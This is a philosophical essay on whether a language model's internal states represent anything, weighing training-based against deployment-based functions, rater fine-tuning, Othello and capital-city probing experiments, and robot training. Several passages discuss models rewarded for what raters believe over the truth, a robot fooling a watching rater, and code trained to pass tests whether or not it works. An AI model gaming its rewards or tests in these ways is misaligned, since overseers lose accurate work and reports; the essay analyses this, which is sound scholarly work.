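According to *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025), a network with more weights than it needs contains many patterns of weights, something like a population, and gradient descent strengthens the useful ones and weakens the rest. This describes A and B well. But if training only filtered patterns that were there from the start, it would resemble a stack of ever finer sieves, which Arthur doesn't count as cumulative selection because nothing new appears. Training does more than filter when it changes what a unit responds to.

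A teleosemantic theorist may not need to settle whether any of this counts as selection. Shea counts learning from feedback as a source of functions alongside natural selection, and Dretske's chicken had no competitors either. A's weight rose because A was active when there was a dog, just as the chicken's brain state gained control of the chicken's movements because that state occurred when there was a poisonous caterpillar. This explanation would be just as good if the chicken's brain had calculated the change instead of arriving at it by chance.

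Unlike in the animal cases, the adjustment that raised A's weight corrected a failure rather than rewarding a success, because it came after the network got a picture wrong. But A had still helped, since without it the output would have been 0 instead of 0.5. This partial success explains how A gained its influence. When the network gets everything right, its weights stay the same, so full success would explain why A keeps that influence.

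On this view a part gets a function only if it helped. B ends up doing almost nothing. A large network may contain by-products too, just as a heart's thumping is a by-product of pumping blood. A part can also lose its role. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add numbers that wrap round, as hours do on a clock. The network first memorised the answers to its training examples and did badly on new ones. Later it developed a general method and shed the parts that had done the memorising. A theorist who thinks only recent selection counts could say that those parts had a function for a while and then lost it.

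Training preserves the weights, but the activations are supposed to have the content. An activation lasts only while the network handles an input, and the exact pattern may never have occurred before. A bee's dance can also be new, but selection favoured a systematic way of producing and using dances. Training can likewise favour a systematic way of producing and using activations.

Williams (2026), in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, describes an approach on which an internal state has the function of representing something outside the model if training selected the state for carrying information about that thing. Williams traces this approach to Patrick Butlin's *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2023), to Coelho Mollo and Millière, and to Goldstein and Levinstein. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves conclude more cautiously that language models can meet the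 conditions teleosemantics sets.

### Functions the engineers never thought of

A network is also an artefact, and people usually give artefacts their functions. A spoon is for eating because someone made it for that. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists several accounts of how artefacts get their functions. Some philosophers hold that the designer's intentions determine the function, and others that users determine it by what they do with the artefact. Still others apply the causal-role or etiological account of function to artefacts.

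The parts of an ordinary machine seem to get their functions from the designer's intentions. An engineer who puts a piston in an engine believes it will turn the pressure of burning fuel into motion, and intends it to do so. But nobody puts a dog detector into a neural network. Engineers specify how many units there are, how they connect and how the training program will score the output, and unit A develops as a result.

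According to Williams, Hurshman argues in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that engineers can give a part a function only if they have certain beliefs about how it works. They have no such beliefs about the parts of an opaque network, so those parts have no functions derived from anyone's intentions. If Hurshman is right, any functions these parts have must come from another source, and training is the obvious candidate.

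Williams replies that intentions can give a part a function indirectly. An AI system has a *deployment function* if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A part of the system has its own deployment function if it contributes to the system's function, even when the engineers don't know that the part exists.

Williams illustrates this with the concrete the ancient Romans used in harbours. It lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans did not know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. Williams concludes that the minerals had the function of forming those structures, because that was how they helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

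This seems a good answer to Hurshman, provided that we can find out what a part contributes. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) takes a similar approach, judging whether a network fulfils its function by breaking it into parts and working out what each contributes. Researchers can test a part's contribution by altering an activation and watching the output. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a language model given the text "I ate these". If changing one pattern of activations makes "apple" more probable than "apples" as the next word, the pattern probably helps the model keep track of whether a noun should be plural.

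### Three requirements

Williams thinks an account of these functions should set a standard that a part can fail to meet, allow for misrepresentation, and help explain what people who study AI systems want to understand. On Williams's view, training-based functions meet the first two requirements, but only deployment functions meet all three.

The standard is meant to separate deployment functions from Cummins's causal-role functions, which they otherwise resemble. A chatbot that people use to answer questions is *supposed* to answer them, so Williams says a part malfunctions if it fails to make its characteristic contribution.

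The word "characteristic" matters because, if the definition gave a part a function only while it contributes, a part that contributes nothing would have no function, just as a heart that can't pump has none on Cummins's account. Suppose a damaged file has scrambled the weights of one part of a chatbot. Williams can say that the part used to contribute, or that the same part still contributes in undamaged copies of the chatbot. The first answer relies on history after all, though on the history of the chatbot's use rather than its training. The second fails if the damage affects every copy. A training-based account explains the malfunction more simply, since the part is there because of what it did during training.

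The accounts also differ when a system never does its new job. Suppose a company deploys a language model to forecast share prices, and its forecasts are no better than guesses. The model has the deployment function of forecasting and fails at it. But no part of the model contributes to forecasting, so no part has the deployment function of tracking the market or can misrepresent it. On a training-based account, the parts keep whatever functions training gave them and may be performing them perfectly. Neither result seems absurd, but deployment functions allow for error only in parts that generally work, which limits how well they meet the second requirement.

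In favour of the third requirement, Williams points out that researchers look inside AI models to predict how they will fail, correct bad behaviour and make them more useful. They mainly want to know how a part affects the tasks people now use the model for, and the part may have played a different role in training.

That is a fair description of much of this work, but it doesn't make training irrelevant. If most of the dogs in the training pictures had been on lawns, the small network might have kept relying partly on B, and it would do badly with dogs on beaches. The training history would explain this weakness and help researchers look for others. Williams could reply that an engineer can discover the weakness without the history, by testing the network on pictures of beaches. Researchers can often repair a model knowing only how it works now, but to train a better one they also need to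 know why it came to work that way.

People can use one model for many purposes. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) points out that a model's training objective may differ from its deployment objective, and that both may differ from what an institution or a user wants. The definition of a deployment function doesn't rank these purposes, so a part may have several functions at once.

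Word2Vec, a method from 2013, trains a small network to predict missing words. Researchers then take out some of the weights and treat them as lists of numbers standing for words, which they use in translation and many other tasks the network wasn't trained for (Grindrod 2024, *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*). On a training-based account, the numbers keep the function they acquired in predicting missing words, unless further training gives them a new one. On Williams's account, they get a new function as soon as someone builds them into a translation system, which fits how engineers think about them. Umeå University announced a talk that would apply teleosemantics to Word2Vec and discuss how far intentions determine an artefact's function.

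### Sydney or Canberra

Williams's example of a divergence is a chatbot that engineers trained to predict the next word and that people use to answer factual questions. The two accounts would conflict if, for example, 60 per cent of the people who write "The capital of Australia is" continued with "Sydney" and 40 per cent with the correct answer, "Canberra".

Training usually penalises a language model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose the training text completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 40% of the time. A model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.4 will have an average penalty of about 0.67, while a model that gives "Sydney" 0.1 and "Canberra" 0.9 will have one of about 1.42. Training therefore favours the first model, although the second is closer to the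 truth.

Suppose the first model contains a part whose activation depends on the city people most often name as a country's capital. For most countries this is the right city. Training favoured the part because it helped predict text, and people now rely on it when they ask the model about geography.

| Country | City people usually name | Actual capital | Is the activation accurate if its function comes from training? | Is it accurate if its function comes from deployment? |
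|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | Paris | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | Sydney | Canberra | Yes | No |

If the part's function is to track what people write, its activation is accurate in both cases, and the user gets a wrong answer only because people are wrong about Australia. If its function is to track capitals, its activation misrepresents Australia's capital. Someone trying to fix the chatbot will probably prefer the second description because it locates the mistake inside the model.

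However, Williams's definition doesn't clearly give this result. It says that a part's function is whatever the part does to help the whole system. The part helps the chatbot answer questions by tracking what people write, which usually matches the facts, so tracking what people write also seems to qualify as its deployment function. As with the frog's detector, we need a rule for which effect in the series of helpful effects determines the content.

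The training-based answer is also less clear in practice than in the table. I stipulated what the part tracks, but training on text can also favour states that track the subject matter, since some grasp of physics helps a model predict a physics textbook. Fine-tuning complicates this further. If the raters know that Canberra is Australia's capital, fine-tuning will correct the model's mistake, and the part may acquire a function closer to its deployment function. If they prefer answers that merely sound right, fine-tuning will move the part towards that standard instead of prediction or truth.

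### Borrowed purposes

Deployment functions depend on what people want, so they may seem to give an AI system only *borrowed* content, like that of a written word. A frog's state, by contrast, has *original* content, which doesn't come from anyone else's thoughts.

Explaining an artefact's content as borrowed from people isn't circular, as long as those people have original content. But deployment functions can't explain where content comes from in the first place, which is why Shea set designed functions aside.

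An artefact might borrow its content from people, or only its purpose. A blue line on a map stands for a river because the mapmaker decided that it does. Nobody decides in this way what a part of a chatbot represents. People supply a purpose, and what the part represents depends on how it actually serves that purpose. They can therefore be ignorant or wrong about what it represents, even though this depends on the purpose they supplied.

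Oddly, this dependence still means that the same activation can be accurate in one copy of a network and inaccurate in an identical copy. Suppose a sociologist starts using the same chatbot to find out what people believe about capital cities. For her purposes, the part's job is to track what people say, and its activation for Australia is accurate. For a student checking homework on another computer, the same kind of activation may be inaccurate, even though nothing inside the two copies differs. This is quite sensible if we want to know whether the answers are good enough for each user. But if the question is what the model itself represents, this approach seems to describe what the activation represents *to* each user, which was the trouble with letting a neuroscientist decide what counts as normal for someone's brain.

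Training-based functions also depend on human purposes, because engineers decide how the program will score the outputs. But once training is running, the functions it produces don't seem to depend on anyone's intentions. A chicken that learns to avoid certain caterpillars acquires the same function whether the caterpillars got into its yard by chance or a researcher put them there. Similarly, if a training program started by accident, it would still strengthen unit A for the same reason. By contrast, a network produced by accidental training would have no deployment functions until someone found a use for it.

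The results for the two accounts are reversed if lightning assembles an exact copy of a trained chatbot. The copy has no training history, so its parts have no functions on a training-based account. But if people began using it to answer questions, its parts would have the same deployment functions as those of an ordinary chatbot, because these functions don't depend on training. The deployment-based account may therefore appeal to anyone who finds it strange that two chatbots could give the same answers in the same way when only one of them represents anything. However, having deployment functions doesn't show that the copy has original content.

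### What the sentences mean

Whether a model's activations represent anything is a different question from whether its sentences mean anything. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the model to a person who pronounces French sentences without knowing French. She has beliefs and desires, but it is an open question whether the sentences mean anything when she says them.

Grindrod argues that philosophers have mostly approached the meaning of a language model's sentences in the wrong way, by asking whether the model meets the conditions for having mental states with content. Grindrod finds it implausible that language models are sources of mental content, but denies that this makes their sentences meaningless. Grindrod thinks we should instead apply theories of linguistic meaning, including Millikan's theory of language. Such theories hold that the meaning of someone's words depends partly on an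 existing language.

On Millikan's theory, words have functions because people keep reproducing them, and people do so because the words have helped speakers and hearers. The word "Canberra" has long helped people direct one another's attention to the city. A chatbot produces the word because of that practice, so the word can keep its function whatever happens inside the chatbot.

Like a chatbot, a parrot reproduces words from an existing language, but Grindrod begins from the familiar view that it doesn't use them meaningfully. On that view, copying words isn't enough to use them meaningfully. A defender of the Millikan-style argument could say that the parrot would repeat the sounds even if they had never helped a listener, whereas engineers train and keep chatbots because readers can use their sentences. Grindrod also applies Gareth Evans's account of names, on which a model can use a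 name meaningfully but can't be one of the *producers* of the naming practice, the people whose dealings with the thing named keep the name referring to it.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* explains the meaning of ChatGPT's outputs by its designers' intentions. Steffen Koch had argued that the names a model uses refer in the way Saul Kripke described for people. I can refer to Einstein, even if I have false beliefs about him, because I got his name through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. The article objects that a language model doesn't take up names from people's posts in this way. It uses the posts as data about which words tend to follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without considering their content. The article supports this partly with ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, which are weak evidence because they largely repeat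 what people have published about such models.

It proposes instead that a chatbot's sentences can be true or false because its designers built it to produce true ones. A thermostat that displays the temperature as 70.3 degrees states a truth in this sense, although it has no beliefs. An accidental duplicate of a language model, which was never trained on anything people had meant, would not state truths. This account is stricter than Williams's account of internal parts, which would let people give the duplicate a function just by using it.

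We also use a sentence to say something about whatever it names, which is called *predication*. Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) adapts ideas from teleosemantics to explain predication.

Both Grindrod's argument and the appeal to designers imply that a chatbot's words can mean what they ordinarily mean in English. If a chatbot writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the sentence is false. But the activation that led it to write "Sydney" could still be accurate, if training gave that activation the function of tracking what people usually write.

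## What contents a language model's training would fix

Even if training gives functions to a chatbot's activations, we still have to work out what those activations represent. The activation that leads a chatbot to write "Sydney" could be about the capital of Australia, the words people usually write, or what the people who rated its answers believe. The facts, people's usual words and the raters' beliefs mostly agree, so past success fits all three interpretations fairly well.

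### A dictionary in an unknown language

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have meaning beyond what people read into them. He imagined trying to learn Chinese, without knowing any other language, from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more symbols, never to a dog or a tree. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise the same problem for language models, which turn words into vectors, or lists of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, but that similarity is a fact about how people use words.

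Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the worry in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages by telegraph. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the castaways. Its replies may be sensible, but it has never connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) points out that the story is strongest if only causes and information can link a state to the world.

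Giving the octopus pictures wouldn't be enough. If it linked the signal for "coconut" to a stored image, we would still have to explain what made the image about coconuts.

### Two conditions and two routes

The published version of the argument, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), takes two conditions from teleosemantics. A state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

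Coelho Mollo and Millière think the condition about information is the easier one to meet. People write about things they have dealt with, so their text carries traces of those things. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because others have told us or written about it, and a language model is one more link in such a chain of communication. Williams sees a difficulty here because people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or false. That makes the information patchy, but an animal's alarm can also be useful when its information is patchy.

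The condition about selection is harder. A language model's immediate function, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call its *proximate* function, is to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. We can judge how well it does that from the text alone. They argue that a model can also have an *ultimate* function, such as describing the world correctly, which it performs by predicting tokens.

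They appeal mainly to fine-tuning as the source of such a function. In their simplified example, judges pick the more truthful answer in each pair. Activations that carry information about the facts help the model produce the answers judges prefer, so training reinforces those activations because they carry that information. The model can still make mistakes, because a state can have this function and fail to perform it.

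Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning, a fairly marginal procedure, should determine whether a model has content, when models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that content and impressiveness are separate matters, since quite simple animals have states with content, and that even a brief procedure can introduce a new standard of success. They have since added that fine-tuning has become much more central to what models can do, which weakens Grindrod's premise that it is marginal.

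They accept a strange consequence of this answer. Suppose engineers train one model on text and then fine-tune it, while another model, trained only on text, ends up with exactly the same weights by coincidence. On this view, the states that got their content from fine-tuning in the first model don't have that content in the second. Shea's view of the swamp monkeys has a similar consequence.

### What prediction alone could teach

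The other route is training on text alone, without raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that this can favour internal states about the world, at least in limited domains. Each fact can be stated in many ways, so a network can save space by storing the facts instead of every sentence that states them. Suppose a body of text names the capitals of 50 countries, using the same 40 wordings for each. A network that memorised every sentence would store 2,000 items, while one that stored the 50 pairs of country and capital and the 40 wordings would store only 90.

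This seems a good reason to expect more than memorised sentences, but a weaker reason to expect facts, because the 50 pairs could just as well link each country to the city that writers *believe* is its capital. The saving would be the same, and the text comes more directly from writers' beliefs than from the facts.

Representing the facts has an advantage when writers make different mistakes. Williams describes a model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography. The model might start from the actual capital and then adjust its prediction away from the truth. If it also has to imitate experts, children and liars, one record of the facts with an adjustment for each group could take up less space than a separate record of each group's beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) likewise takes seriously the hypothesis that models track whether sentences are true,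 because doing so is useful in many contexts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that examples in a user's message can set a task. If the message pairs names of colours with the numbers that screens use to display them, the model's success at continuing the list depends on the colours, and its processing may favour activations that suit the task. But the weights don't change, and the activations disappear once the model has finished. This hardly seems to count as a history of selection, unless training had already selected the model's ability to pick up tasks in this way.

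### Words in place of things

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from the same theory of content and rejects both routes. It argues that the selection history of current models doesn't direct their states at the world. Before fine-tuning, their activations represent statistics about which words occur together. Fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. The paper also argues that a system can understand things without states directed at the world, so it doesn't conclude that models are incompetent.

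*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model trained on text learns patterns in what people say about the world, not in the world itself. For example, it learns that "Paris" occurs with "France" and "capital".

A language model receives only text, but this can't settle the matter alone, because an eye receives only light, and few people think we see only light. Text could be to a language model what light is to an eye. The better argument for the conference paper concerns what counted as success. A frog's ancestors benefited from their eyes when they swallowed a fly, which is something beyond the light. A model trained to predict text succeeds by matching more text. An inner record of the facts may help it do so, as with the writer who is bad at geography, but its score never depends directly on the facts.

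The dispute over fine-tuning is about the people who rate the model's output. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that teleosemantics became credible as an account of creatures without language, whose inner states had to help them feed and flee. A language model has to produce adequate language, and Cojocariu thinks its history of selection connects it to the world only through its raters. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that people can alter the training text and the ratings however they like, so nothing guarantees that a model's states match the world.

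Teleosemantics doesn't require a guarantee, though, because content depends on what actually happened. A researcher could have painted yellow stripes on harmless caterpillars before the chicken learned to avoid striped ones, but only the caterpillars the chicken actually ate matter. So the objection that people *could* have distorted the ratings is weaker than it looks, and we need to know what the rewards actually followed.

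In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant avoids the question about inner states by treating the whole language model the way philosophers of science treat scientific models. On this view, the model represents a class of appropriate pieces of language that its makers have constructed, and people use it mostly to generate fictitious members of that class. This may describe well what people do with a language model, but it leaves open what any activation inside it is about.

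### A thousand rated answers

In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, the judges prefer the more truthful answer. But a judge can only prefer the answer that seems more truthful to her. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and earns a reward for an answer if and only if the raters believe it. The raters are right about 900 of the questions and wrong about the other 100.

| What the model's answers follow | Rewards earned | True answers given |
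|---|---|---|
| What the raters believe | 1,000 | 900 |
| What is true | 900 | 1,000 |

Training favors a state that tracks the raters only because of the 100 questions the raters got wrong. If they had been right every time, both states would have received 1,000 rewards, and the rewards would not have distinguished between the two contents. The same problem arises for Fodor's frogs in a pond where all the small, dark, moving things are flies.

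It also matters whether the raters' errors follow a pattern. A network can learn to mistake a country's most famous city for its capital if the raters always do. But if the raters were just tired, nothing in the questions distinguishes the 100 they got wrong, so no state can do better on new questions than one that tracks the truth. That state would miss some rewards because of the raters' mistakes, but training would have no other state to favour over it.

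Suppose the raters' errors follow a pattern, and training has favoured a state that tracks the raters' judgments. The chatbot tells them that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and they approve. The table shows what the main theories seem to imply about whether the state behind this answer is in error. Most of these theories are about animals, so applying them to a chatbot requires inference.

| Theory | What the state represents | Is it accurate? |
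|---|---|---|
| Millikan | What the raters believe | Yes |
| Papineau | What the raters believe | Yes |
| Dretske | What the raters believe | Yes |
| Neander | A pattern in the wording of the question | Yes, if the pattern is there |
| Shea | What the raters believe | Yes |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Which city is the capital | No |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | What people believe | Yes |

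Millikan would ask how the state led to success in the past. Later parts of the network used it to produce answers, and raters rewarded those answers for matching their beliefs. Her theory lets a predator alarm mean *predator* even when most of its signals are false, because the false alarms don't help explain why the alarm persisted. But false answers that matched the raters' beliefs received the same reward as true ones, so they do help explain the state's past success. Her theory therefore gives no grounds for counting them as failures.

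Papineau derives the content of a vervet's alarm call from what its hearers do. They climb trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Each call is true when the response to it helps them survive. If we replace survival with reward, the chatbot's state is true when its answer earns approval, which happens when the raters believe the answer.

On Dretske's theory, the state was recruited, if at all, as an indicator of the raters' beliefs, because it indicated those without exception and the truth only nine times in ten. Neander's theory fits worst. It requires something that causes the state, but only the words reach the network when someone asks a question, not the city or the raters' opinion of it. However, Neander offers her theory only for sensory perception, so she doesn't have to accept this result.

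Shea's rule is to choose the correlation that most directly explains the success. That would favour the correlation with the raters' beliefs even if the raters had never been wrong, since they would have rewarded true answers only because they believed them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that feedback always reaches a learner through some intermediate step. The chicken's brain changed because the chicken felt ill. A state that tracked whatever would make the chicken feel ill would have predicted the feedback even better than one that tracked poisonous caterpillars, but we don't conclude that the chicken represents only its own digestion. Perhaps the raters are likewise only part of the mechanism that delivers the reward, and training rewards truth.

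This is a good reply, but the chicken's illness has a function of its own. Feeling ill evolved because it kept birds away from poison, so when harmless food makes a chicken feel ill, something has gone wrong by an existing standard. The raters' approval has to get its standard from the engineers, who presumably want it to follow the truth. If the engineers check the ratings and throw out mistaken ones, what they want affects the weights, and the case for truth becomes much stronger. If nobody checks, the model is more like Shea's rat, which acquired a task function by pressing a lever that stimulated its own brain.

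Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to give all of a model's states the same kind of content. The conference paper's conclusion is most convincing where the raters share a mistake that nobody corrects, and least convincing where their errors are scattered. An engineer trying to catch the chatbot's mistakes would care which kind of content a state has, because if the state behind "Sydney" represents what raters believe, reading it correctly wouldn't tell her whether the answer is true.

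### When inner patterns match the world

Some researchers look for content in the arrangement of a model's activations, without first asking about rewards. They have found many structural correspondences, like the one between the cells in a rat's hippocampus and the places around the rat. In one early language model, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" was roughly the vector for "queen".

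Williams also describes a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, who gave three language models prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive. They compared the resulting activations with a standard three-dimensional colour space, in which colours that look more alike are closer together. Similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but greater than chance would explain, even though the models had no visual input.

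Matches like this are too easy to find to count as representation by themselves. The system may not respond to the relation at all, as with the ranking of the vervets' alarm calls. Even if it does, the relation may match something irrelevant. For example, the distances between states of a frog's brain could mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy by chance.

The colour study also has a less far-fetched alternative explanation. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that reflect how the colours look, so a model that tracked only the use of the words would match the colours too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that networks of different designs can have similar inner arrangements without being sensitive to the same property of their inputs.

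Williams therefore requires that the model *exploit* the correspondence. Later processing must be sensitive to the inner relation, and the model must do better at its task when the inner relation matches the outer one more closely. Williams takes these requirements largely from Shea.

Whether an answer is a success depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it. A model that nobody has retrained still answers "Warsaw", which correctly predicts what people write but is wrong about Poland. Williams uses the model's training history to decide whether its task is to predict text or to track the facts. Training on text rewards probable words, so the answer is a success for a model with no other training. But if raters have rewarded a model for honest and helpful answers, Williams thinks that tracking the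 facts can be part of its task, in which case the same answer is a failure.

### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers can test whether a model uses a state by working out what information the activations carry (*decoding*) and then changing the state. The clearest results come from small or artificial cases.

In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a network only to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. The network was given no rules and no picture of the board. Later that year, Nanda and colleagues found patterns in its activations that corresponded to whether each square was empty, held a disc of the player about to move, or held an opponent's disc. When they changed the pattern for a square from an opponent's disc to the player's own, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

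Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these activations have the function of carrying information about the board. The experiment shows that the network uses them, but the moves in an Othello transcript determine the position on the board, so a state that tracks the position always tracks a complicated feature of the transcript too. The rewards couldn't separate these contents, just as they couldn't separate truth from belief when the raters were never wrong. A computer can also generate legal transcripts without a physical board, and then it isn't clear what the state would be about other than an abstract game.

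Capital cities give a less artificial test. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied how language models answer "What is the capital of Poland?" after seeing the same question answered for France. In certain layers, the model added a vector to its activations that changed its best answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". For example, if activations had only two numbers, and (2, 1) led to "Poland" and (2, 4) to "Warsaw", the added vector would be (0, 3). If (5, 1) led to "China", adding the same vector would give (5, 4), which should lead to "Beijing".

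This is roughly what happened when the researchers inserted the added vector from the question about Poland while the model processed other prompts. The model's top answer changed from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". Often the right city moved up the model's ranking of possible answers without reaching the top, and in 37 per cent of cases the intervention had no effect. Still, the successes are good evidence that later processing responds to this relation between activations.

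They are weaker evidence about content. Beijing is the capital of China, but it is presumably also one of the cities people most often mention with China. A better test would use countries like Australia and Nigeria, where the most frequently mentioned city isn't the capital.

Chen and colleagues came closer to testing whether a match with the world helps. In 2023 they trained a *probe*, a simple separate program, to read a city's latitude and longitude from a model's activations when a prompt named the city. They did this with two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then pushed the activations towards or away from those the probe associated with the city's actual position, and asked the model which country the city was in. Pushing the activations away made the answers much worse, while pushing them towards the actual position helped only a little, perhaps because the models were already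 about as accurate as they could be.

Williams has two reservations. First, both models had learned only from text, so on Williams's account the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were as continuations of text, not how often they were true. Second, the researchers tested only the match with real geography. Showing that the models exploit this match would require comparing it with others, such as a match with how often place names occur together.

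Williams proposes making that comparison directly, by adjusting a model's activations to match the actual capitals more closely, then adjusting them to match the cities people usually mention, and seeing which change helps more. This would be very informative about a model trained only on text. With a fine-tuned model, the result may depend on how we score the answers. In the example of the thousand answers, a change that made the model follow the truth would score 1,000 against the alternative's 900 if we counted true answers, but 900 against 1,000 if we counted approved ones. So we would have to know what training rewarded before we could interpret the experiment.

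None of these experiments shows why a state arose. To find out, researchers could fine-tune two copies of the same model with raters who make different mistakes. If a decoded state came to follow each group's mistakes, that would support the view that it represents what raters believe. But the state might keep following the facts in both copies while a later part of each network changed the answer to suit its raters. A chatbot that said "Sydney" could then contain an accurate representation that Australia's capital is Canberra, and the theories on which the approved answer is accurate would have been applied to the wrong state.

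### Models trained to act

Human raters matter less if training depends on the results of a system's actions. But Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think that giving a language model a body is enough to give its states new content. SayCan, a robot from 2022, uses a language model to break an instruction such as "clean up my drink" into steps, which a separate system carries out. Whether the robot succeeds makes no difference to the language model's weights, so on their view the model's states mean only what they meant before it was connected to the robot.

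In a 2026 post on the Brains blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say the most interesting systems have changed since the first version of their paper. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series learn from images, language, the robot's movements and task descriptions together. Training favours some of these systems' inner states because they help the robot choose actions that change its surroundings in the right way.

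This brings the robots closer to Shea's robot with its charger, but it doesn't always remove the problem with raters. If a person watches the robot and decides whether it has picked up the sponge, a robot that holds its hand in front of the sponge might earn the same reward as one that grasps it. A sensor in the hand would be harder to fool in that way. A similar problem arises when training rewards a model for writing computer code that passes a test. Nobody has to believe anything about the code, but the training history favours code that passes the test, whether or not it works.

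A commenter on the post, Wojciech Kryszak, objects that engineers also tune simple controllers, such as those that keep an oven at a steady temperature, because the settings guide successful behaviour. He asks what the difference is, since people judge success in both cases. Someone who thinks Shea's robot represents its position could answer that there may be no difference in kind, and that an oven controller might also have very simple content.

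Many AI systems now combine language models with stored notes, search tools and programs that run in a loop. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content in such a system belongs to the model, to one of the other parts or to the whole system. They also suspect that a model's contents may not match human concepts at all. In the example of the thousand answers, the model might do best by tracking some mixture of familiarity, politeness and length that raters tend to like and that nobody has a word for, rather than truth or the raters' beliefs.

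### What Burge would ask of a network

Burge would first ask whether a network has perceptual constancies, because he thinks nothing can perceive without them. He developed this criterion for animals, so applying it to networks is an inference.

Suppose we want to say that a state of a network that receives images represents white. The network should go into that state for a white surface in both dim and bright light, but not for a grey surface that sends the camera the same amount of light as a white one. A state that depended only on the amount of light would register the light without representing the surface.

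Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions, has states about the world, because success at matching involves nothing beyond the pictures and captions. They are more hopeful about chatbots that learn only from text and ratings. On Burge's criterion, by contrast, CLIP would be the better candidate for perception if tests showed that it had the right kind of constancies. A chatbot that receives only text wouldn't be a candidate, since no light or sound from a coconut reaches it, but it might still represent coconuts without perceiving them.

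Passing the test might not satisfy Burge either. He uses an animal's needs and activities to help settle whether it perceives surfaces or patterns of light, and an image network has no need to eat or navigate. A teleosemantic theorist could offer the network's training history as a substitute, but Burge would probably regard that as the kind of explanation he rejects.

Language has something like a constancy. A model might go into the same state on reading "the capital of France", "the city where the Louvre is" and a French sentence that mentions Paris. Schulte's argument about toads would then imply that the state doesn't represent any of those strings of words, because no single string was present each time the state was useful. This would count against the view that the state is only about wording, unless we allow a long list of alternative wordings as a content. It wouldn't settle whether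 the state was about Paris or about what people believe about Paris, because both stay the same when the wording changes.
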